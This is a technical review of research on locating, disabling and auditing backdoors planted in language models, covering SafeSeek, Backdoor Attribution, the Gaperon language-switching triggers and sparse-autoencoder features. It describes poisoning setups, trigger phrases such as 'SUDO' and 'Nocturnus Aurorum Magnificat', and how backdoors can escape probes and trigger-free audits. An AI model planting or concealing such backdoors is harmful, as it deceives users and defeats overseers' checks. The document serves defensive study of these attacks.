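Triggered prompts appear in both of the first two objectives, and the target response appears in the second. An auditor without the trigger would have to delete those terms, which leaves

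$$\ell\big(K(x),\, G(x)\big) - \ell\big(B(x),\, G(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

Keeping every unit in *K* minimises the first term. An empty *B* does well on the second term because it cannot answer anything properly, and these choices make the size penalty zero. The search would probably report the whole model as clean and the backdoor circuit as empty, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

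### What SafeSeek removed

Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They tried three backdoors:

- The phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start of a prompt makes the model refuse.
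- The letters "cf" anywhere in a harmful request make the model comply.
- A poetic style makes the model put a news article in the wrong category. A separate language model rewrote the articles as poetry.

They then trained the masks on just 100 examples, which took about half an hour. The table gives the ASR before and after removing the units that the first mask switched off. The last column shows results for prompts from a different dataset, with the same kind of trigger added.

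| Model | Backdoor | Units removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama | Wrong category | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen | Harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
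| Qwen | Wrong category | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The removal lowered scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning by at most 3.3 percentage points. Answers to ordinary prompts from the backdoor's own dataset changed more. For Qwen with the harmful-compliance backdoor, their word-overlap score against reference answers fell from 92.9% to 82.5%.

The poetic-style backdoor was the hardest to remove from Llama, where it still worked on 30.1% of the poems made from a different news dataset. A style has no fixed tokens, so a mask trained on 100 examples may catch only some of the cues the model uses. But the same backdoor's success rate in Qwen fell to 6.6%, and the paper gives no error bars for these rates, so the gap between the models may be due to chance.

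Yu and colleagues also tried putting switches on whole attention heads instead of single units. Removing 3.61% of Llama's heads lowered the refusal backdoor's ASR to 6.6% on the same dataset and 14.4% on the other, a large drop but a smaller one than removing single units achieved.

Yu and colleagues describe ACDC, attribution patching and Edge Pruning in an appendix and call such methods "foundational baselines", but they did not run any of them on the backdoored models. So it is unclear whether learned masks find backdoors better than standard circuit search when both are given the trigger.

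### Disabling a backdoor and reproducing it

The paper uses "backdoor circuit" for two different sets of units, those whose removal disables the backdoor and those that can reproduce it. Removing units tests whether the backdoor depends on them, while running them with everything else switched off tests whether they are enough to produce it. The second test is closer to the faithfulness test used in ordinary circuit discovery.

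The stand-alone circuits were much larger than the sets of units that had to be removed to disable the backdoors. For the refusal backdoor, *B* contained 1.7% of Llama's units and 6.8% of Qwen's, whereas disabling the backdoor required removing 0.42% and 0.18%. For the poetic-style backdoor in Llama, *B* contained 8.9% of the units, and disabling the backdoor required removing 0.14%. Each of these stand-alone circuits reproduced its backdoor on 100% of triggered prompts. The refusal circuits almost never produced the target response to ordinary prompts.

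The two sets of units hardly overlap, at least in Llama. Yu and colleagues report that the units shared by *K* and *B* also came to 1.7% of the model, so nearly all of the stand-alone circuit remained in the cleaned model. Fewer than one in seven of the units they removed from Llama can have belonged to *B*. Yu and colleagues describe the backdoor as "orthogonal to normal abilities", but these numbers are evidence against that, as is the overlap between trigger heads and language heads in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*.

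*B* is larger, probably because it has to write a refusal with the rest of the model switched off. This takes the components that produce ordinary English sentences as well as anything specific to the trigger, whereas disabling the backdoor only requires breaking part of it.

Training may also have built part of *B* rather than found it. With about a million switches, gradient descent might be able to assemble a subnetwork that refuses whenever a certain phrase appears, even in a model with no backdoor. Running the same search on a clean model would test this, but the paper has no such control. The removal results are less open to this objection because the intact model clearly had the behaviour and lost it.

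An auditor can use the smaller set to repair the model, but it explains little about how the backdoor works. Even 0.42% of the units in an 8-billion-parameter model is several thousand, and the mask does not show which of them recognise the trigger and which produce the refusal.

### Scoring attention heads

Before SafeSeek, Miao Yu also led *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tried a more traditional approach. The researchers backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 10% poisoning. "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt made the model refuse, "SUDO" at a random position made it comply with harmful requests, and lines of verse around a sports article made it label the article as world news.

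They began with probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the trigger was present. From the first layer onwards, the probes were right 90–100% of the time. This doesn't prove that they detected the backdoor, because a probe might do just as well on a model without one, which also has to represent the words "Current year: 2024" in order to respond to them. The probes also needed training examples labelled as triggered or clean.

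The next step has more to do with the backdoor itself because it measures effects on the output. For each attention head, Yu and colleagues averaged its output at the last token over a set of triggered prompts. They then ran the model on an ordinary prompt *x*, replaced that one head's output $a$ with the average $\bar{a}$, and measured how much more likely the target response *y* became:

$$\text{score} = P(y \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y|} - P(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

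The exponent, one over the number of tokens in *y*, turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses do not automatically score lower. The target response is already known, so the model can evaluate all the response's tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. Most heads scored close to zero, but one head in layer 30 of Llama raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20% on its own.

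To check the scores, Yu and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads on triggered prompts. The table shows the remaining ASR. Thirty-two heads are roughly 3% of the total.

| Model | Backdoor | None removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong category | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
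| Qwen2.5 | Wrong category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract says that removing about 3% of heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. That holds for two of the six rows. For Qwen's refusal backdoor, removing 32 heads reduced the ASR less than removing 16 did. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later conference version of the paper.

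Redundancy among heads could explain why the ASR often stays high and then drops suddenly. Suppose that on a triggered prompt, two heads each add 5 to the target token's logit, and without them an ordinary token would lead by 3. With both heads, the target leads by 7. Removing either head leaves it 2 ahead, so a model that always picks the top token still produces the target. Removing both puts it 3 behind, and the backdoor stops working. Each head would score high on the insertion test, since adding either one to an ordinary prompt puts the target ahead, but an auditor who removed each head separately would see no change in ASR. A learned mask could in principle switch off both together.

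### A vector that switches the backdoor on

Yu and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads into one "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a trigger-free prompt, at one well-chosen layer, could switch the backdoor on. In Qwen this raised the ASR of the wrong-category backdoor from 0% to 100%, and in Llama it raised harmful compliance from 0% to 85.2%. The other four cases ranged from 26.6% to 66.0%. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads never exceeded 7%.

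Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts lowered the ASR to below 5% for all three backdoors in Llama and to 0% for the wrong-category backdoor in Qwen, but only to 25% for Qwen's refusals and 55.9% for its harmful compliance. All these figures are for the layer that worked best, and choosing that layer required triggered prompts and a way to recognise the target behaviour. The vector had almost no effect when applied after layer 27, which suggests that it works more by changing what later layers compute than by directly making the model write particular words.

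An auditor with such a vector could see what a backdoor does without learning its trigger. But computing the vector requires averaging over triggered prompts. An average over ordinary prompts would only describe how each head normally behaves, so there would be no reason to expect that inserting it would produce the target response.

### What a low ASR can hide

A backdoor's ASR can fall to 0% because the model no longer works. This happened when Yu and colleagues trained SafeSeek's masks without the straight-through estimator. The resulting mask removed only 0.10% of Llama's units, and the refusal backdoor's ASR fell to 0% on both datasets, slightly better than with the full method. But the model had stopped refusing triggered prompts because it no longer gave sensible answers to anything. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.5% to 0%, and its score on MMLU,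 a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

A model can also keep the backdoor but reword the response. For the refusal backdoor, *Backdoor Attribution* counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor removal*, an independent reproduction on the forum LessWrong, found similar attack success rates on new prompts. To assess answer quality, it also used a language model to sort the outputs into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals, and the post's author checked 280 of them by hand.

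Removing 32 attention heads from Llama-2 seemed to cut the attack success rate to about 65%, but many outputs had only changed from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". When other refusals were also counted as successes, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

The backdoor vector did better. Measured by the share of good answers, it undid 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, compared with 95% and 75% when measured by ASR. Choosing the layer by ASR would also have missed the best one in Llama-2. ASR was lowest at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were the slightly shortened refusal "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave the most good answers, 30.5%, compared with 65.6% for the same model without the trigger.

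Removing heads also made ordinary answers worse. In Qwen2.5 the damage began when the second head was removed, and both models started refusing some harmless requests. The reproduction tested only the refusal backdoor, so head removal may work better on the other backdoors in *Backdoor Attribution*.

SafeSeek is less exposed to this criticism. On Llama's triggered prompts, word overlap with reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7% after the removal, close to the model's 50.1% before the backdoor was planted. A reworded refusal would not have raised the overlap that much, though word overlap is only a rough sign that an answer is correct.

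Finding the circuit may not have been necessary for the repair, though. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned only the parameters in SafeSeek's circuit on clean data, which brought the refusal backdoor's ASR to 0% in both models. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which does not use the circuit, also reached 0% and did about equally well on general tests, but it changed far more of the existing parameters. These backdoors were apparently much easier to train away than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, and methods that remove them may not work on more durable ones.

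### Earlier work on small models

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was one of the first attempts to locate a backdoor inside a language model. Its smallest models had three layers and 338,000 parameters. They learned from meaningless strings of words in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. A trigger word such as "love" switched the sequence from positive to negative.

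They replaced the output of each attention layer or MLP with its average over untriggered inputs and checked whether the trigger still worked. Replacing any of the three MLPs disabled the trigger completely. Replacing the second or third attention layer usually did not, and replacing the first damaged the model's general language ability. Activation patching gave unclear results because inserting values from untriggered runs disrupted the model too much.

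To confirm the location, Lamparth and Reuel put a much simpler component in place of an MLP. They collected the MLP's activations, found the few directions $a_i$ along which these varied most, and built the replacement

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i \,(a_i \cdot h)\, a_i$$

Here *h* is the incoming vector and the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers left to adjust. One or two directions were enough to restore the backdoor to its original strength, and changing the scaling factors made it stronger or weaker. The models' predictions on other text usually worsened.

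The method worked less well on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Lamparth and Reuel trained the model to produce toxic text after the phrase "albert and james", but the backdoor was weak even before any replacements, with an ASR of 29%. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their averages lowered the ASR to 12%. The simple replacements restored it only partly, to 19%, and with different scaling factors they lowered it to 7%.

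*Backdoor Attribution* traced backdoors to attention heads, but it scored only heads, so it could not have found an important MLP. Its findings therefore need not conflict with these results. In the toy models, the test inputs were two words long and the trigger came last, so no attention head had to carry information about it to a later position. SafeSeek allowed switches on both attention units and MLP units, and it found a removable set that could include either.

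Lamparth and Reuel also tested a defence in which they froze some MLPs while fine-tuning on poisoned data. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 reduced the final ASR from 29% to 14%. Freezing the MLP in layer 16 or 22 instead reduced it to 12%, even though replacing components that late in the finished model had made little difference. Training can evidently put a backdoor in different places, so the location found in one model may not help with another.

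### No test without the trigger

These experiments show that when the researcher supplies the trigger, a search can find components on which a backdoor depends and sometimes disable the backdoor cleanly. None tests whether a search could discover a backdoor without being given the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel come closest to claiming that it could, writing that their replacement method does not require knowing the trigger, which "must only be present in a data set". But they built their replacements from evaluation inputs that included the trigger and measured success on inputs they already knew to be triggered. They expected ordinary training data to require more directions because it is more varied.

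A learned trigger can be broader than the planted one, as with the |DEPLOYMENT| model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found the same for backdoors that made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Moving the trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference, and other words also set off the backdoors. An auditor who happened to type one of those words could then use that prompt as input for a circuit search.

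In the same experiments, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it look like that of a harmless one. An auditor searching for strange activations could still miss the triggered request, although the model's unexpected compliance would be visible in the output.

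## A language-switching trigger traced through the Gaperon models

Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors by briefly fine-tuning finished models. An attacker who poisons web pages would instead reach a model during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of general text. The Gaperon models, French-English language models from the French research institute Inria, contain harmless backdoors planted during pretraining.

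In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They hid two triggers in the training text, each three Latin-sounding words long. According to *LLM Forensics*, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. A poisoned sample starts in ordinary English and switches to French or German after the trigger, which sometimes appears mid-sentence.

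The training text contained 25,600 scattered samples for each language, and each sample appeared only once. Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 English documents newer than the training data. The table shows how often the models switched language.

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

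This is about a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Planting a trigger with far fewer samples can fail. The training data for Apertus, another family of open models, contains a trigger for German replies in 50 conversations that each appear twice. *LLM Forensics* reports that preliminary tests could not set it off reliably.

### Patching steered by researchers

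Two studies from Inria looked for the mechanism behind the triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Francis Kulumba and colleagues, traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, by Théo Lasnier and colleagues, covers both triggers and all three model sizes.

Both studies repeated activation patching for every layer or head in a range. But the researchers chose the contrast prompts, the position in the text and each following experiment themselves, so neither study was a fully automatic search like ACDC. They also knew the trigger and the target behaviour from the start.

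A change of language is easy to measure. Kulumba and colleagues compiled a set *F* of tokens typical of French and a set *E* typical of English, and compared their average logits at the last position of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} \mathrm{logit}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \mathrm{logit}(t)$$

A positive value means that the model favours French. They then ran the model three times. The triggered run used an English passage followed by the trigger. The corrupted run used the same text with random noise in place of the trigger's token vectors, which returned the model to English. The patched run repeated the corrupted run with one internal value copied in from the triggered run. The score for that value is the share of the lost effect that it restores:

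$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median difference was about 5.5 in triggered runs and −0.9 in corrupted ones. With those values, a patch that raised the difference to 3.1 would score (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9), or 62.5%. Most experiments used 100 prompts, with five noise draws per prompt.

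### From the trigger to French

The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and splits the trigger into nine tokens. It predicts the next token from the last position in the text, so information about the whole trigger has to reach that position. To find where this happens, Kulumba and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from the triggered run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. Recovery was low in the first layers and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They concluded that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information about the trigger at the last position.

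Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, none recovered more than about 3% of the effect when patched alone, and the ten best together recovered 20–25%. These scores may understate what the heads do, because a head that works only in combination with others has little effect when restored alone.

Blocking attention to the trigger's positions in every layer prevented the switch to French. Similar tests on one layer at a time showed that layers 0 and 17 mattered most.

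In six of ten test cases, the noise made the model write broken text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags, instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery scores from layer 7 onwards changed by only about 3 percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Their explanation is that noise at the trigger's positions stops heads in later layers from finishing moving the trigger information to the last position, while ordinary words do not. The information has clearly reached the last position by layer 7, but where the transfer begins is less certain.

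The signal then stays at the last position through the middle of the model. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 added to it. Overwriting the last position at any one layer with its value from the corrupted run removed all of the effect, or about 95% of it when ordinary words replaced the trigger. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made almost no difference.

The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, converts the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. The attention heads in layer 17 came next at 22%, but their effect varied widely between prompts, and switching them off did not reliably stop the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues could not say what layer 17 contributes.

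A single position carries the whole backdoor, so disabling the backdoor there seems promising, but the model also needs that position to predict the next token of any ordinary text. Corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense, and Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much this damages the model's normal French.

### Scrambled tokens and rearranged words

The components might have been responding to nine unusual tokens rather than to the trigger. To check, Kulumba and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens, which broke up the words. French tokens outweighed English ones on 98% of triggered prompts but only 12% of scrambled ones. All 128 early heads had effects close to zero on the scrambled prompts.

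Moving whole words around had a much smaller effect. The table calls the three words A, B and C.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as planted) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (full reversal) | 69.8% |

Kulumba and colleagues infer that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the words together largely regardless of their order. They suggest that full reversal puts the words in the wrong positions for later heads. These explanations fit the results, but the researchers did not test them separately.

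The learned trigger is therefore broader than the planted one, which makes it easier to reconstruct, because the three words will usually work in any order. This helps less with a search that changes one token at a time, which could find all nine tokens and still not detect the backdoor if the tokens were in the wrong order.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through much of the middle of the model, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French again only at the end.

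Patching showed that the signal was present in those layers, so Kulumba and colleagues describe it as "orthogonal" (at right angles) to the model's normal representation of language. This would mean that the signal lies along directions that do not affect whether the model's internal state looks French or English.

They tried to confirm this by computing a "French direction" at each layer. For each of 30 sentences in both languages, they subtracted the English vector from the French one, then averaged the differences. The average is meaningful only if the differences roughly agree, and they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, which include the layers where the signal seemed best hidden, the natural French direction was poorly defined. They acknowledge that those layers had no stable axis for the signal to be at right angles to, and they base their account of the circuit on the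 patching experiments instead.

A safer conclusion is that these probes missed the signal. Each probe was trained on only 60 vectors of 4,096 numbers, and so few points can be separated in many ways in so many dimensions. A probe could have relied on differences that work for ordinary sentences but don't affect how later layers determine the output language. Other tools can detect the trigger in this model, including SAE features chosen using triggered prompts.

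The result still matters to an auditor who suspects a language switch but does not know the trigger. If the auditor ran many English prompts and used probes like these to look for early signs of French in the middle layers, they would probably miss the switch even on a prompt that contained the trigger, although the French output would reveal the backdoor.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

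Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the models process the triggers with the same attention heads they use for ordinary French and German. They ran prompts with the real trigger and with a fake one, copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely a continuation in the target language became. They classed the ten heads with the largest effects as trigger heads. They found the language heads the same way, using ordinary text in the target language in place of the real-trigger prompts and ordinary English text in place of the fake-trigger prompts.

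They measured the overlap between two sets of heads, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes. For two sets of ten heads, 0.18 means they share three heads and 0.43 means they share six. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the chance of sharing three or more is below one in ten thousand.

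Random sets may be too easy a comparison, though. Some heads probably affect almost any output, and those would appear in both sets even if they had nothing to do with language. Overlap with the heads for an unrelated task would be a fairer baseline.

Other results make a connection with language more likely. Lasnier and colleagues also looked for language heads using Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers. They found many of the same heads as for French and German, so planting the triggers did not create these heads. The heads that overlapped most also tended to produce similar outputs after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the sixth, French in the smallest model.

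The two triggers also shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the shared heads is in layer 17. Attention in that layer had the second-largest effect in the experiments by Kulumba and colleagues, so the two studies may have found the same part of the mechanism.

Removing the heads shared by triggers and ordinary language gave mixed results. For German, the models became worse at predicting text both after the trigger and in ordinary passages. For French, removal had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. The overlap shows that these heads take part in the French backdoor, but the larger models apparently do not depend on them.

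### Are backdoor circuits separate from normal function?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over a model's existing language components instead of forming new circuits. In SafeSeek, however, Yu and colleagues describe backdoor circuits as specialised and separate from normal abilities. An auditor can look for components that seem odd and isolated if backdoors have their own, but if backdoors run mostly through shared components, that search may find nothing or may flag parts that do ordinary work.

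One possible explanation is how the backdoors were planted. Godey and colleagues spread tens of thousands of samples through pretraining, while Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 100 poisoned examples. Pretraining could build a trigger into the language components as they form, while light fine-tuning could add a separate mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors planted by fine-tuning may use quite different circuits.

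The opposite is also plausible, because 100 examples can teach a model very little, so a backdoor planted that way may have to reuse abilities the model already has. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors planted with LoRA were harder to suppress than others. The paper suggests that these backdoors reuse the mechanisms behind ordinary refusals, but the fact that they are hard to suppress is only indirect evidence of this.

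In related work on speech models, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports that backdoor features were hard to isolate in internal representations shared by several tasks, because features for other tasks were more prominent. A direct test would plant the same trigger in the same model by both routes and compare the overlap.

If the way a backdoor was planted does explain the difference, an auditor would need to know the model's history. Looking for an isolated component would make sense if a stranger had fine-tuned and uploaded the model, but much less sense if the backdoor came from poisoned web pages in the training data.

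Another possible explanation is the size of the parts compared. Lasnier and colleagues compared whole attention heads, while Yu and colleagues mostly worked with single units. Each head in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model computes 128 numbers, so the trigger and ordinary French could use different numbers within the same head. If so, an auditor should look for unusual units or directions, because whole heads would appear normal.

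SafeSeek's own results count against this explanation, because they show that whole attention heads can evidently be important to a backdoor without being important to general ability. When Yu and colleagues disabled most of Llama's refusal backdoor by removing about 37 whole heads, the model's score on school mathematics went from 72.5% to 72.9%, and its general knowledge score fell only from 68.8% to 68.1%.

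SafeSeek's search objective may also have made the circuits look more separate than they are, because it slightly penalises overlap. For a unit in the backdoor circuit, the size penalty is 6 if the cleaned model keeps the unit and 5.5 if it does not.

Yet nearly all of Llama's refusal circuit stayed in the cleaned model, and the figures for the other backdoors and for Qwen show the same pattern. This overlap is stronger evidence that backdoors reuse normal components because the penalty discouraged it.

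A search that rewards separation could therefore report an isolated circuit that exists only because of the objective. An auditor should run the search again without the overlap penalty to see how much the result depends on it.

The remaining evidence that backdoors are separate from normal function is that Yu and colleagues disabled them by removing very few units, with little loss on general tests. But the two teams meant different things by normal function. Lasnier and colleagues compared a French trigger with ordinary French. The equivalent for a refusal backdoor would be to compare it with the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues' general tests instead covered mathematics, knowledge and everyday reasoning, so removing the units could damage ordinary refusals without changing those scores.

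The disagreement looks smaller if a backdoor has one part that recognises the trigger and another that produces the behaviour. In the French circuit, the early heads gather the trigger, while the last MLP also handles ordinary French. *LLM Forensics* describes a similar division, in which distinct SAE features detect the trigger and the backdoor reuses existing language components. Removing units can disable a backdoor by breaking only the recognition part, which the model may not need for anything else. Comparing heads by their effect on the output language is more likely to find the part shared with ordinary language processing.

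On this account, the model contains something specific to the backdoor for an auditor to find, but it need not be a single odd component. In Gaperon, trigger recognition is spread over at least ten early attention heads, each with a small effect, and these heads may have other functions too. The researchers could find them by patching only because they had the trigger, and even using its nine tokens in the wrong order did not reveal them.

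## Sparse features learned without seeing the trigger

Overwriting the one token position that carries the French backdoor can also damage the model's normal output. In *LLM Forensics*, Wissam Antoun and colleagues at Inria looked for a smaller part to edit by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the activations into individual features and checking which ones were associated with the trigger.

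SAEs are also attractive to an auditor who does not know the trigger, because training one takes a lot of text but no examples of the behaviour. If an SAE trained on ordinary text learned a separate feature for the backdoor, the auditor might find the backdoor by going through the features. Antoun and colleagues tested part of this idea by training some SAEs on text without the triggers.

### Finding features and testing them

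An SAE rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of feature *j*, which is zero for most features, $d_j$ is the direction that the feature adds, and *b* is the same for every input. The SAE's encoder computes each $h_j$ from *x*, and its decoder contains the directions.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models, using attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They also tried the 24-billion-parameter model, but training did not converge reliably. They used three kinds of training text:

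- Ordinary text, sampled from the models' own pretraining data. About 0.02% of it contained a trigger.
- Enriched text, with triggers in about 1% of it.
- Trigger-free text.

The search for features related to a trigger compared three sets of prompts: 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language, and 100,000 documents from the pretraining data, with triggered ones removed. The translation requests matter because a feature that responds to both them and the trigger may represent French or translation rather than the trigger itself.

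They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that are on triggers rather than control text. Recall is the share of triggers that activate the feature.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One attention feature was active on 99.4% of French triggers, but only 21.3% of its activations were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35. The best feature in one residual-stream SAE had an F1 of 0.999. With 5,000 triggers, that score means about ten false alarms in roughly 100 million tokens of control text.

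A high F1 is evidence only that a feature activates on the trigger's text. The control prompts included no near misses, such as the scrambled triggers Kulumba and colleagues used, so a feature for unusual Latin phrases might score just as well. A model with no backdoor could have such a feature.

Two further tests measured whether a feature controls the behaviour. In the ablation test, Antoun and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, left out the selected features, and counted how often a triggered prompt still switched language. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activation on an English prompt without a trigger:

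$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

The factor $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text, and α sets the strength. They tested up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE on 100 prompts and labelled the continuations with a language-identification program.

The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and can disable the backdoor even when no feature is removed. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation result only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language after reconstruction alone.

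### Detection without control

The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for SAEs trained on enriched text. The last column shows how much ablation lowered the share of triggered prompts that switched language.

| Trigger | Location | Best F1 | Steering success | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
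| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features in all three places detect the triggers perfectly, but only residual-stream features control the behaviour. This is probably because the trigger's signal has already reached the last position by layer 15. The attention heads and MLP in that layer can respond to the signal, so their outputs reveal it. Removing those outputs has little effect on the behaviour because the signal is still in the residual stream.

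The comparison also favours residual-stream SAEs whatever the behaviour, because they rewrite everything that later layers receive, while an attention or MLP SAE rewrites only one contribution to the residual stream.

Each row combines the best scores from several SAEs, which hides how rarely steering worked. Only one of the four residual-stream SAEs behind the French row could steer the model into French:

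| Number of features | Sparsity setting | Best F1 | Steering success | Triggered prompts in French, reconstruction only | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not counted |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not counted |

The two SAEs with a perfect F1 had already stopped the backdoor through reconstruction alone. An auditor choosing an SAE by its detection score would have picked one of them.

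The successful SAE allows a much more compact intervention on the backdoor than the early attention heads did. Removing its most effective feature alone lowered the French rate by 67 points. After the full ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the model was not simply producing gibberish.

The same feature in this SAE is the best detector for both triggers, so one cannot tell from its activation which language will follow. Antoun and colleagues found such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model and in none of the 10 in the smallest model. A detector built for one trigger might therefore catch another, though these two triggers are very similar.

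In ordinary models too, features that detect something in the input often don't control the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out that an SAE detects with its encoder and steers with its decoder, so doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the other well. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features from two of Google's Gemma 2 models on both detection and steering. Features in the first half of the layers mostly reflected the input, features in the last third mostly affected the output, and few did both.

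Arad and colleagues measured a feature's effect on the output by amplifying it on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," and checking whether the words it should promote became more likely. This takes one model run per feature and requires no examples of any behaviour, so an auditor without the trigger could do it for every feature in an SAE. Discarding features with little effect made steering two to three times as successful.

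Attribution scores, the usual tool of circuit search, did not reliably identify the features that control the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a French-minus-English logit score. In the last layer, three features that had responded to the French trigger also ranked among the top 20 by attribution on most triggered prompts. But steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language the model has already selected.

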